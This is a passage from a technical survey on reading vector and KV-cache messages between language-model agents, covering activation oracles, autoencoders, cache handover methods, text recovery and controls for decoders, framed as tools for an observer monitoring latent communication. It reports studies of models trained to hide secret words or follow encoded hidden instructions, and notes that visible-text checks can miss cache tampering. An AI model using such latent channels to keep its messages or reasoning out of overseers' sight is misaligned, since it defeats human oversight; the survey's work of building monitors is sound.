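They then asked how much of a concept's vector is available for such reports. They took the hidden state for the request "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average over 100 other concepts, and split the result into the best combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they also prevented later layers from copying the concept back into the lens directions.

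The model may still use the other 93%. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage that called for an adjective, it wrote one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the prompt asked for the part of speech. A vector message could likewise affect its receiver through properties that the model would not report when asked to describe the vector. But variance measures size, so the 93% figure doesn't show what share of the useful content lies outside the lens directions.

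### Training a model to answer questions about vectors

A trained decoder does not depend entirely on what the original model can report. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about hidden states. Its training data are synthetic conversations in which an instruction gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder receives hidden states from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training makes the decoder more likely to give the right answer, which is known from the instruction. On the same six kinds of factual question, Li and colleagues measured 64% for a decoder trained this way.

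Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mixture of about one million examples. They added yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the decoder writes up to 20 tokens that came before or after the vectors. Any text can supply examples of this last task, so its training data is practically unlimited.

An Activation Oracle receives a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder for each vector and a question. After the decoder's second layer, the software adds each vector v to the hidden state h at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

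$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling lets one decoder accept vectors from different layers, but it also removes the vector's length, so the oracle's descriptions can't include anything that a message encodes in that length. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on a single H100.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, a model followed a hidden instruction given in encoded form, and the oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no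 access to vectors and just lets the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

The oracles often answer wrongly because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented details and vague answers. They criticise the LatentQA questions because the vectors may not contain the answers, and training on such questions teaches the decoder to guess.

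Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the replacement questions. It split a model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second. The decoder receives vectors from the first part only, so the question should be hard to answer from that part's words but plausibly answerable from its vectors. This change raised the score on the paper's collection of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all the paper's changes together raised it to 0.435. According to the paper, the improved decoders still frequently invent details.

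Three of their practical findings would matter for messages:

- More vectors help. When the question was why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last vector and 2.10 with the last 50.
- The written answer can hide a usable signal. Oracles based on Qwen tend to write "No" to yes/no questions. In a test for flattery their accuracy was 50%, yet the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, with a ROC AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).
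- Repeated answers are more reliable. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When the researchers drew ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

### Turning the text back into a vector

The decoders described so far write an answer without checking it against the vector. If the observer can turn the text back into a vector, they can check the answer by comparing that vector with the original.

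Vec2text, from 2023, uses trained models to recover passages from their text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that a separate model calculates for a whole passage, usually for search, unlike the token embeddings at a language model's input. One trained model makes a first guess at the passage. The software calculates the guess's embedding, and a second trained model compares it with the target embedding and rewrites the guess. The software then embeds the new guess, and the cycle repeats. The models are trained on passages paired with their embeddings to reproduce each passage word for word. Later work aims to avoid training a separate decoder for each embedding model.

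For an agent message with paired text, the observer can calculate the vectors for a guessed text by running the sender on its original prompt followed by the guess. This works less well after latent steps, because there may be no text that produces the same vectors in the sender.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the problem by training a second model to produce the vector. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, writes a description z of a hidden state h. Another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only the description and produces a reconstruction R(z). Training reduces the error

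$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a low reconstruction error. Neither needs a correct description to imitate, but training was unstable when both started as plain copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each vector. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states after this first stage, and 60% to 80% after full training.

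The two models could also achieve a low error by developing a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and reordering their points. The explained variance fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the descriptions mention. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, reconstructed vectors from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between them to the model's hidden state. When this change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

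Descriptions that allow good reconstruction can still contain false claims about the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and hardly changed during training. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring positions. Deleting a true claim usually raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. In a description of an agent's message, the general subject would therefore be more trustworthy than details such as names or days.

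| Method | Input | Training data | What training or selection favours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | A message vector | Records of networks and people playing the same game | The phrase that produces the closest belief | A phrase from the human games |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | One hidden state and a prompt | None, if both models are the same | Nothing | A continuation of the prompt |
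| LatentQA, Activation Oracles | One or more hidden states and a question | Texts with questions and known answers | The known answer | An answer |
| vec2text | The embedding of a passage | Passages and their embeddings | The exact passage | A passage |
| Natural language autoencoders | One hidden state | Ordinary text, with summaries at the start | A small reconstruction error | A description |

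### Descriptions that do not come from the vector

Suppose a decoder receives a vector from a text about the United States and correctly answers that the currency is the dollar. The vector may contain "dollar", or it may contain only "United States", with the decoder adding the currency from its own training. Li and colleagues asked whether decoders provide privileged information, which an observer can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by reading its input or questioning it.

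The first comparison replaced the vectors with the original text. On the six kinds of factual question, LatentQA averaged 64% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same model, without any training on vectors, also averaged 64% when given the text and the question. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model scored higher, at 68% to LatentQA's 61%. These questions therefore can't show whether a decoder reads anything from the vectors beyond what is in the input text.

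Li and colleagues then showed that the decoder could be recovering that text. Following vec2text's training set-up, they trained a Llama model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from layer 15's hidden states. An ordinary Llama model answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone and again averaged 64%.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained the sending model, but not the decoder, on texts about these people, and then took vectors from prompts that mentioned a person without giving the attributes. When the attributes fitted the names, as with a typical food from the country a name suggests, LatentQA identified the country in 72% of cases. The decoder had evidently been guessing from the names, because this figure fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the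 attributes among the people, and accuracy was 0% for every attribute when they invented both the names and the attributes.

In a more worrying reverse test, Li and colleagues trained a decoder on facts about invented people that the sending model had never seen. The decoder's answers matched those facts in 27% of cases, averaged over the six attributes, compared with 24% in a related test where both models had learned the facts. Both averages include lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the decoder did no better when the sender had learned the facts.

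These failures may occur because the decoder cannot read the facts or because the vectors do not contain them in a usable form. A simple classifier trained directly on the vectors averaged only 25%, which suggests that the vectors are part of the problem.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. They trained an oracle on vectors from the original model and applied it to a copy that had learned the invented facts, so the oracle had never seen them. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without decoder training to about 14% with the full mixture. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, where the choice of training data made no clear difference. The copies themselves answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes/no versions, which again suggests that their hidden states encode the facts weakly. Together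 with the secret-word results, the test shows that decoders can report some facts that are absent from the text, but it doesn't show that they do so reliably.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue instead that a question gives the decoder a hint, because "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already contains a plausible answer. A natural language autoencoder receives no question, so a mention of Russian in its description is stronger evidence. When they trained their own question-answering decoders, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by about 10%. One decoder, asked about a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. But the autoencoder's descriptions contain false details too.

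The objection applies less broadly to messages between agents. If the sender has read a private document that the observer has not, a decoder that only recovers the document's text is very useful, but the same output is worthless if the observer gave the decoder that text beforehand. Decoders should therefore be judged on whether the vectors add anything to what the observer and the decoder already have.

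### Controls for a decoder

Three controls test this, and each rules out a different source of content.

**A decoder that sees only the task text** has the same architecture and training as the full decoder but receives no vectors. If it scores as well as the full decoder, the score is not evidence about the vectors, as with the 64% results above. Bauer and colleagues used a simple version of this baseline when they gave Qwen3-8B the complete text and asked why its reasoning was about to change direction. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with 50 vectors, which was higher than this baseline.

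**Shuffled vectors.** The decoder receives the right question and task text but the message vectors from another example. Li and colleagues' shuffled dataset is a different control, which moved the facts and left the vectors in place. A drop in accuracy alone is ambiguous, because unfamiliar or contradictory vectors could confuse a decoder that normally ignores them. A better test is whether the answer matches the message that the vectors came from. Suppose the right message says that Ana is away on Tuesday and the substitute says Friday. If the decoder changes its answer to "Friday", that information must have come from the vectors.

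**Facts absent from the prompt.** The evaluator gives the sender a randomly chosen fact that neither the decoder nor the task text contains. For example, if Ana's day off is equally likely to be any of the five weekdays, a decoder without the vectors can't exceed 20% accuracy on average. The evaluator must also keep the fact out of the decoder's training data, because Li and colleagues' reverse test shows that a decoder may otherwise repeat what it learned in training.

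The first two controls take little compute, and the second works with a finished decoder. The third requires new runs of the sender, but it is the only one that gives an exact chance level.

Decoding is also harder when the agents run different models. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral-8B to read vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged about 8% on the factual questions, compared with 64% when Llama read its own vectors. The safest choice is therefore a decoder built from a copy of the sender's model.

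### Training a decoder on agents' messages

It is unclear whether anyone has trained a text decoder on vector messages between language-model agents. The closest published examples decode vectors within a single system. *LatentRAG* trains its model to reconstruct the written thought or search query from the latent vectors that replace it. In *CoLT* (2026), a language model produces vectors that stand for a step of its reasoning, and a smaller decoder turns them into text. The decoder starts from the main model's first layers, and the two are trained together.

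Joint training makes decoding easier because it also changes the vectors. An observer who wants to read an existing sender's messages can't count on that. The following procedures combine parts of the published methods, but the combinations have not been tested.

With paired text, the observer lets the sender write many messages and saves the vectors H, the text Y and the task text T. Full-length Interlat messages and StateBridge messages would both provide such pairs. In StateBridge, the sender's private reasoning needs separate treatment, because Peng and colleagues discard its hidden states and keep only those of the part meant for the receiver. The observer should save the vectors before any adapter or rotation changes them, then train a copy of the sender to write Y from H and T. A second copy learns to write Y from T alone. The difference between their predictions estimates how much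 the vectors add:

$$G = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{k} \log_2 \frac{p(y_k \mid H, T, y_{<k})}{q(y_k \mid T, y_{<k})}$$

Here p is the probability from the decoder with vectors, q is the probability from the text-only decoder, and G is in bits per token. If the text-only decoder gives "Tuesday" a probability of 20% and the decoder with vectors gives it 80%, the vectors contribute 2 bits at that word.

Such a decoder would learn little from last-layer states that the logit lens doesn't already show, but it would be more useful for middle-layer states. Its training target is only the written message, so training doesn't reward it for reporting that the sender nearly chose Friday. To recover content beyond the text, the observer has to add questions whose answers come from elsewhere, such as the sender's later writing, as in Bauer and colleagues' training data, or a private fact placed in the sender's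 prompt.

Without paired text, there are three possible training targets:

- *Substitute text.* The decoder learns to produce what the sender writes when it restarts without latent steps. It may then learn what the sender usually says in such situations rather than what the vectors contain, so the text-only control is essential.
- *Known facts.* The observer varies facts in the sender's prompt and trains the decoder to state them. This follows the belief-based approach, since it connects each vector to the situations that could have produced it. The decoder learns only about the kinds of facts that the observer thought to vary.
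- *Reconstruction.* The observer trains a natural language autoencoder on the latent vectors. The initial summaries can come from ordinary text that the same model has read. This needs no list of facts, but it carries over the method's false details, and it treats each vector separately although a message may consist of dozens.

A decoder trained only on ordinary hidden states might also work on latent steps. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly valuable for models that reason in vectors. But latent steps can produce states unlike those in the training data, and an oracle usually gives an answer even when it can't decode its input.

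Some messages are further removed from text than any of these. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), the agents are models that fill in a masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. A trained encoder compresses an agent's hidden states into four vectors of 128 numbers each. The matching "decoder" produces more vectors, not text, and these influence the receiver's next round. The system averages the messages from all other agents before the receiver gets them, so an observer must save each agent's vectors before the averaging to know what that agent contributed.

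## Key-value caches as messages and the text that can be recovered from them

A KV cache is the largest kind of vector message, with 73,728 numbers per position in Qwen3-8B, but part of it is the easiest to turn into text. The caches that agents send usually include the positions of the sender's prompt, and an observer with the model's weights can look up the tokens at those positions. If the sender also took latent steps, the cache contains further positions that never had a token.

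### How LatentMAS builds and hands over a cache

LatentMAS produces both kinds of position. Zou and colleagues tested it in two designs. In the hierarchical one, a mathematics, a science and a code agent work separately, and a fourth agent combines their results. In the sequential one, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in a chain:

1. The planner processes its prompt, which contains its instructions and the question, and fills its cache.
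2. It takes up to 80 latent steps. Before each last-layer state goes back in as input, the system multiplies it by the alignment matrix.
3. The system copies the keys and values from every layer, for the prompt as well as the latent steps.
4. The critic loads them in front of its own keys and values, layer by layer, and takes latent steps of its own. The refiner does the same with the longer cache that results.
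5. The solver loads the accumulated cache and writes the answer as ordinary text.

If a Qwen3-8B planner has a 200-token prompt and takes 80 latent steps, its message has 280 positions and takes up 41 MB. More than two thirds of those positions come from text.

The exact formula for the alignment matrix W_a comes from a least-squares fit of the unembedding to the embedding table:

$$\min_{W_a} \lVert \beta\, W_{\mathrm{out}} W_a - W_{\mathrm{in}} \rVert_F^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W_a = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(W_{\mathrm{out}}^\top W_{\mathrm{out}} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} W_{\mathrm{out}}^\top W_{\mathrm{in}}$$

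The factor β accounts for the greater length of hidden states, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable.

Zou and colleagues also prove that the remaining error, ‖βW_outW_a − W_in‖, bounds the distance between the distributions of aligned vectors and embeddings. The proof assumes that every hidden state is a weighted sum of unembedding rows, and that applying the same weights to the embedding table gives a suitable input. Even if both assumptions hold, the bound guarantees very little for Qwen3-8B, because the error Yang and colleagues measured is large.

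Zou and colleagues report that the matrix raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tests, which conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B.

### What the "lossless" theorem proves

Zou and colleagues call the handover lossless because a receiver that loads the cache produces the same outputs as one that processes the sender's inputs again. In LatentMAS, those inputs are the sender's prompt and the vectors from its latent steps.

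The equivalence holds only if both agents have the same weights and the receiver loads the cache before processing its own prompt. If it processed the prompt first and then put the sender's cache in front, the prompt's keys and values would not reflect the message. The software interface that Zou and colleagues use continues a text from an existing cache, which allows the right order.

The theorem compares two ways of delivering the same vectors. It would also hold if the latent steps had produced noise, because the receiver would get the same noise either way. It doesn't establish that the vectors contain the sender's reasoning, that the receiver uses them, or that anyone can put them into words.

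Unlike a text message, a LatentMAS cache also gives the next agent the previous agent's prompt, including instructions meant for another agent. When the agents communicate in text, the next agent receives the previous agent's written reasoning but not the prompt. The solver's own instructions tell it to ignore anything irrelevant in the latent information.

An ablation suggests that this extra material may not help. Zou and colleagues had Qwen3-8B agents reason in text but hand over their caches. By the theorem, each agent then behaved as if it had read everything its predecessors had read and written. The system scored slightly lower than the ordinary text chain on GSM8K (90.1% versus 92.3%), the programming test MBPP+ (68.0% versus 69.5%) and the medical test MedQA (71.2% versus 75.0%).

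### Accuracy, tokens and speed

With Qwen3-8B in the sequential design, Zou and colleagues report these results:

| Test | One agent | Text chain | LatentMAS | Tokens, text chain | Tokens, LatentMAS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 95.6% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 2,085 | 490 | 2.1× |
| ARC-Challenge | 91.0% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2,252 | 529 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 2,324 | 860 | 3.2× |
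| MedQA | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 4,260 | 1,555 | 2.1× |
| MBPP+ | 64.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 3,695 | 1,164 | 2.8× |
| HumanEval+ | 74.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 4,593 | 1,866 | 3.3× |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 38,596 | 8,953 | 4.1× |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 45,088 | 8,699 | 3.8× |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 17,986 | 4,571 | 6.8× |

LatentMAS consistently saves a lot of time and tokens. Averaged over all models and tests, it generated 70.8% fewer tokens than text agents in the sequential design and 83.7% fewer in the hierarchical one. Most of the token savings come from the agents that no longer write anything, but the final agent's answers also became 29.1% shorter. These token counts exclude latent steps. Accuracy usually peaked at 40 to 80 latent steps per agent.

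The gains in accuracy over text are much smaller. The paper's abstract reports improvements of "up to 14.6%", but its results section gives 14.6% as the average gain over a single agent in the sequential design. The average gains it gives over text agents are 2.8% for the sequential design and 4.6% for the hierarchical one. Averaging the differences in the published tables in percentage points gives smaller gains. Across the 24 comparisons with Qwen3 models, the sequential design is 7.7 points above one agent and 1.5 points above text agents, and the hierarchical design is 0.8 points above text agents. The AIME competition has 30 problems, so a lead of 3.3 points on it is a difference of one problem.

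Zhu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) obtained lower scores in *SkillMem*, where they used LatentMAS as a baseline with Qwen3-4B. LatentMAS reached 72.4% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% in the original paper, and 18.0% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The two groups may have used different settings, but such a gap suggests that the method is sensitive to them.

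### Caches translated between different models

The theorem doesn't apply when the agents run different models, because each model computes different keys and values from the same text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes CacheFuse, which combines two models' caches without training by taking a weighted average. The models can differ in size, but their caches must have the same dimensions. The tests used only Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer.

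Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, train a small network, the fuser, to combine the caches. Both models first process the same question. For each layer n of the receiver, the fuser F takes the receiver's own cache C and the cache C^S from the matching layer g(n) of the sender, and adds a correction to the former:

$$C^{\mathrm{fused}}_n = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, C^{S}_{g(n)}\big)$$

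The system pairs the two models' layers from the top down, starting with the last layer of each. If the two tokenizers split a word differently, the system uses the sender token that covers most of the receiver's token. A learned gate at each layer determines whether the system adds the correction. Fu and colleagues keep both language models frozen and train the fuser on 500,000 general examples to improve the receiver's answers.

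With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, their tables give these averages over four multiple-choice tests:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Receiver with a text message from the sender | 42.6% |
| Fused caches, with a second copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4% |
| Fused caches, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 48.0% |
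| Translated cache in place of the receiver's own | 20.7% |

Fusing caches is clearly more accurate than sending text, and it is faster, taking 0.45 seconds per question against 1.6 on one of the tests. However, using a copy of the receiver as the sender already yields 9.5 of the 11 points gained over the receiver alone, so only the last 1.5 depend on the sender being a different model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the trained fuser and a second pass over the question, rather than from information specific to the sender. When the translated cache replaced the receiver's own, accuracy fell below chance, so in this design the sender's cache is useful only as a correction to the receiver's.

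The system in *See What I See, Know What I Think* also works when the receiver has not seen the question. Its adapter removes position information from the sender's keys and pairs sender and receiver layers at the same relative depth. It then passes each group of keys and values through a separate small network and adds position information in the receiver's format. During training, the adapter first learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text. It then learns to make the receiver answer correctly, with the question included in the receiver's prompt only part of the time.

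For six pairings of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, receivers scored 81.6% to 91.4% on GSM8K when they got only the translated cache, and 18.6% to 56.8% when they got only a message written by the sender. The written message is a weak baseline, because the sender could have forwarded the question, which takes a few hundred bytes. The target in the first training phase is the cache that the forwarded question would have produced.

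Another test does include forwarding the full text as a comparison. Two agents each hold one of the documents needed to answer a question, and a third agent receives the question later. With 8-billion-parameter senders, a 4-billion-parameter receiver got the answer exactly right in 56.0% of cases when given translated caches and in 23.8% when given the documents themselves. A single agent with all the documents did so in 35.9%. The adapter was trained on this task, which may explain much of the translated caches' lead.

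### How much of the cache the receiver needs

*See What I See* also reports how much of a cache a system can erase. One copy of Qwen3-4B sent its cache for a question to another copy. The cache has 288 groups of keys and values, eight in each of 36 layers. The researchers estimated each group's importance, then set the least important groups to zero.

When the receiver could also read the question, its accuracy on GSM8K was 88.3% with 10 groups, close to the 91.7% with all 288. Results between those two sizes were uneven. With 50 groups, the receiver scored 87.6% when the ranking selected them and 60.5% when they were random. When the receiver could not read the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

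High accuracy after heavy pruning doesn't prove that the few remaining groups contain the message, because the receiver may be answering mostly from its own copy of the question. Setting groups to zero also doesn't shorten the cache, so the experiment doesn't measure any reduction in the data sent.

An alternative is to drop whole positions. Fu and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with a single model, which processed several worked examples followed by a question. They then deleted the examples' part of the cache. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 63.4% when the examples stayed in the cache and 58.4% when the model never saw them. The keys and values at the question's positions evidently retained most of the examples' benefit, so a cache can reflect text whose positions have been deleted from it.

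### Looking up the tokens at text positions

The tokens at a cache's text positions are easy to identify because of how the first layer works. *See What I See* gives the standard formulas, in which a layer's values are a matrix product of the states that enter its attention. At the first layer, those states are just the token embeddings after normalisation:

$$v_i = \mathrm{norm}\big(E(x_i)\big)\, W_V$$

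No earlier token appears in this formula, since attention has not yet mixed the positions. The position i doesn't affect the result either, because Qwen3 and most other current models encode position by rotating queries and keys but not values. The word "Tuesday" therefore has the same first-layer value wherever it occurs and whatever precedes it.

An observer with the weights can calculate this value once for each of Qwen3-8B's 151,936 vocabulary entries. The table has 1,024 numbers per entry and takes up 311 MB. To read a cache, the observer compares the first-layer value at each position with the table and takes the closest entry. Tokens are ambiguous only if their values coincide after rounding, as when two tokens have identical embeddings.

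Older models such as GPT-2 add a position vector to each embedding, so the observer needs a separate table for every position. Keys can serve the same purpose once the observer undoes their rotation.

This lookup also works if the system drops some positions, because each value can be identified without knowing its neighbours. One of the eight groups in the first layer is probably enough, since it still has 128 numbers to tell the tokens apart. The lookup fails if pruning sets all eight groups to zero, or if the system sends only later layers.

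Translating a cache for the receiver complicates text recovery, so the safest choice is to save the sender's original cache. Otherwise the observer has to adapt the table. A CacheFuse average of two first-layer values still depends only on the token, so a table of averaged values should work if the observer knows both models and the weighting. The adapter in *See What I See* learns to imitate the receiver's own cache, so its output might approximately match the receiver's table. These predictions follow from the formulas and still need to be tested.

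### Are language models invertible?

Without the first layer, the observer has to use states that depend on the whole preceding text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that these states still identify the text. A function is injective if different inputs never give the same output. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of a prompt s, in a model with weights θ. The theorem states that, with probability one,

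$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s; \theta) \neq r(s'; \theta)$$

for all pairs of prompts up to the maximum length.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of being in it. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that gives them different final states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. They also prove that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that small set.

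The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer with smooth components, a finite vocabulary, random initial weights and a finite number of training steps of limited size. Someone who sets the weights by hand can still produce a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

It also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. One Qwen3-8B hidden state takes up 65,536 bits, so it can take at most 2^65,536 different values. There are more sequences of 3,808 tokens than that, so some must share a rounded state. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, though, and the count doesn't apply to a whole cache, which grows with the text.

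Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 realistic prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and the two closest states in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. Models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits had no collisions either.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. It needs the hidden states from one layer at every position. A state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the algorithm can work from left to right. At each position it appends candidate tokens to the text recovered so far, runs the model and keeps the candidate whose state matches the observed one. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

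| Model | Prompts | Tokens recovered | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 seconds |

With GPT-2 Small, trying the candidates in random order took 3,890 seconds. With the two larger models, SIPIT tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

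These measurements are from hidden states rather than caches. Nikolaou and colleagues say SIPIT would apply to a leaked cache, and its search could compare keys and values instead of hidden states. But the theorem does not cover keys and values, which contain fewer numbers than the hidden state the layer computes them from. The search also needs the complete preceding text, so it fails after a dropped position, where the first-layer lookup would continue.

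Text can in principle be recovered from a single last-token state, such as the one that activation grafting sends, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this to future work.

### Why the lookup doesn't work for latent steps

At a latent step, the first layer receives an aligned hidden state instead of an embedding. Its value is

$$v_i = \mathrm{norm}\big(h_{i-1} W_a\big)\, W_V$$

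The hidden state h can vary continuously, so no table can list every possibility. Suppose values have only two coordinates, and the table lists "Tuesday" as (3, 1), "Thursday" as (1, 2) and "Friday" as (−2, 2). A cached value of (1.00, 2.01) at a text position must be "Thursday" with a small rounding error. A value of (0.1, 2.0) at a latent position is also closest to "Thursday", but no token produced it. Choosing the nearest entry for the latent position would be another form of nearest-token projection, with the same weaknesses.

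It would also use less information. The first layer of Qwen3-8B stores 2,048 numbers per position, 1,024 each for the key and the value, while the input vector has 4,096. Many different input vectors therefore produce the same first-layer entries.

The injectivity theorem does not help here because it covers only token sequences as inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise states that language models are invertible when their inputs are restricted to text, but that if any vector is allowed as input, a search may find one that reproduces the output and is nothing like the original input.

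In LatentMAS, however, an observer who has recovered the planner's prompt can run the planner again and obtain the same latent vectors, apart from small rounding differences, without inverting the latent steps. This works because the sender makes no random choices during those steps, so its prompt and weights determine every vector. The observer can then do the same for the critic, whose latent steps depend on the planner's cache and the critic's own prompt.

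The observer then has the exact input vectors and all the hidden states, but still has no words for them. After the rerun, the observer can apply a lens or a learned decoder to those states, or let the sender continue in text. The rerun requires the complete prompt, so a system that drops text positions before sending the cache would prevent it.

### The prompt is not the conclusion

If the agent that looks for a meeting day sends its cache, the lookup may return "Ana is away on Tuesday. Find a day for the meeting." The observer would then have recovered the text positions perfectly but still wouldn't know that the agent had settled on Thursday.

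Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information is not the reason a probe fails to find something in a hidden state. This is true of the input text, but it can mislead when applied to conclusions. A large number determines its prime factors, but reading the number doesn't tell you what they are. Similarly, a state that identifies the prompt determines every conclusion the model would draw from that prompt, including any it hasn't drawn yet.

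This limits how useful the lookup is for systems that translate caches. In Cache-to-Cache, both models have the question from the start, so recovering it from the sender's cache gives the observer nothing new. Anything the sender adds must be in the deeper layers at the same positions.

Zou and colleagues address the problem with a "debug mode" for LatentMAS. Each agent takes its latent steps as usual and also writes text from the same context, but the system passes on only the cache. To test this mode, they selected 80 correct and 20 incorrect final answers by Qwen3-14B on GSM8K and judged the corresponding debug texts by hand. The text was correct for 77 of the 80 correct answers and contained errors for 18 of the 20 incorrect ones.

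The paper concludes that the debug text is a reliable probe. But the same model writes this text about the same question, rather than deriving it from the latent vectors, so a confusing question would cause errors in both the text and the latent steps. The two would agree about as much even if the text described nothing specific to the vectors.

One of their published examples illustrates this with a question about toy prices, in which a doll costs as much as three action figures. The planner's debug text includes a step for the doll's cost. The critic, which is instructed to restate the planner's plan from the cache, writes a plan without that step and then criticises the planner for leaving it out. Either the critic misread the cache or the planner's latent steps differed from its debug text, and the example doesn't show which.

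Zou and colleagues trace the wrong final answer to the refiner, which added the price of a car to the price of the doll. But the claim that the doll's cost depended on the car already appears in the critic's text. An observer relying on the debug texts would therefore place the error one agent earlier, at the critic.

Checks on visible text can also miss changes that someone has made to the contents of the cache.

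## What the vectors contain that a text version leaves out

Even a perfect transcript of the sender's tokens may omit some of the information in its vectors. According to Liu, a hidden state encodes the next word and also the alternatives to it, their relative probabilities, the importance of different parts of the context, and uncertainty. Liu argues that sampling one token loses the rest of this information. Du and colleagues also list several lines of reasoning held at once. The vectors may also show the sender's role, such as planner or critic.

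However, a longer message can restore much of what a single token drops, such as the fact that Friday was nearly as good as Thursday. Vectors have a lasting advantage over well-written text only if they contain something that no text of reasonable length could express.

A text version of reasonable length would leave out an exact copy of all the probabilities. Qwen3-8B assigns a probability to each of its 151,936 tokens, so at about five tokens per entry, a written list would take some 760,000 tokens for a single position. But the ten most likely words would fit into about 50 tokens, and a receiver choosing between two days needs only two of them. A reasonable length therefore depends on how precise the receiver's information has to be.

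### What a probe can show

Most of the evidence about the contents of vectors comes from probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on vectors with known labels. A linear probe gives each label c a score, which is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, and picks the highest:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot h + b_c)$$

A researcher could test whether hidden states contain Ana's day off by collecting states from many prompts with different days, fitting the weights w and b on some of the states, and measuring accuracy on the rest.

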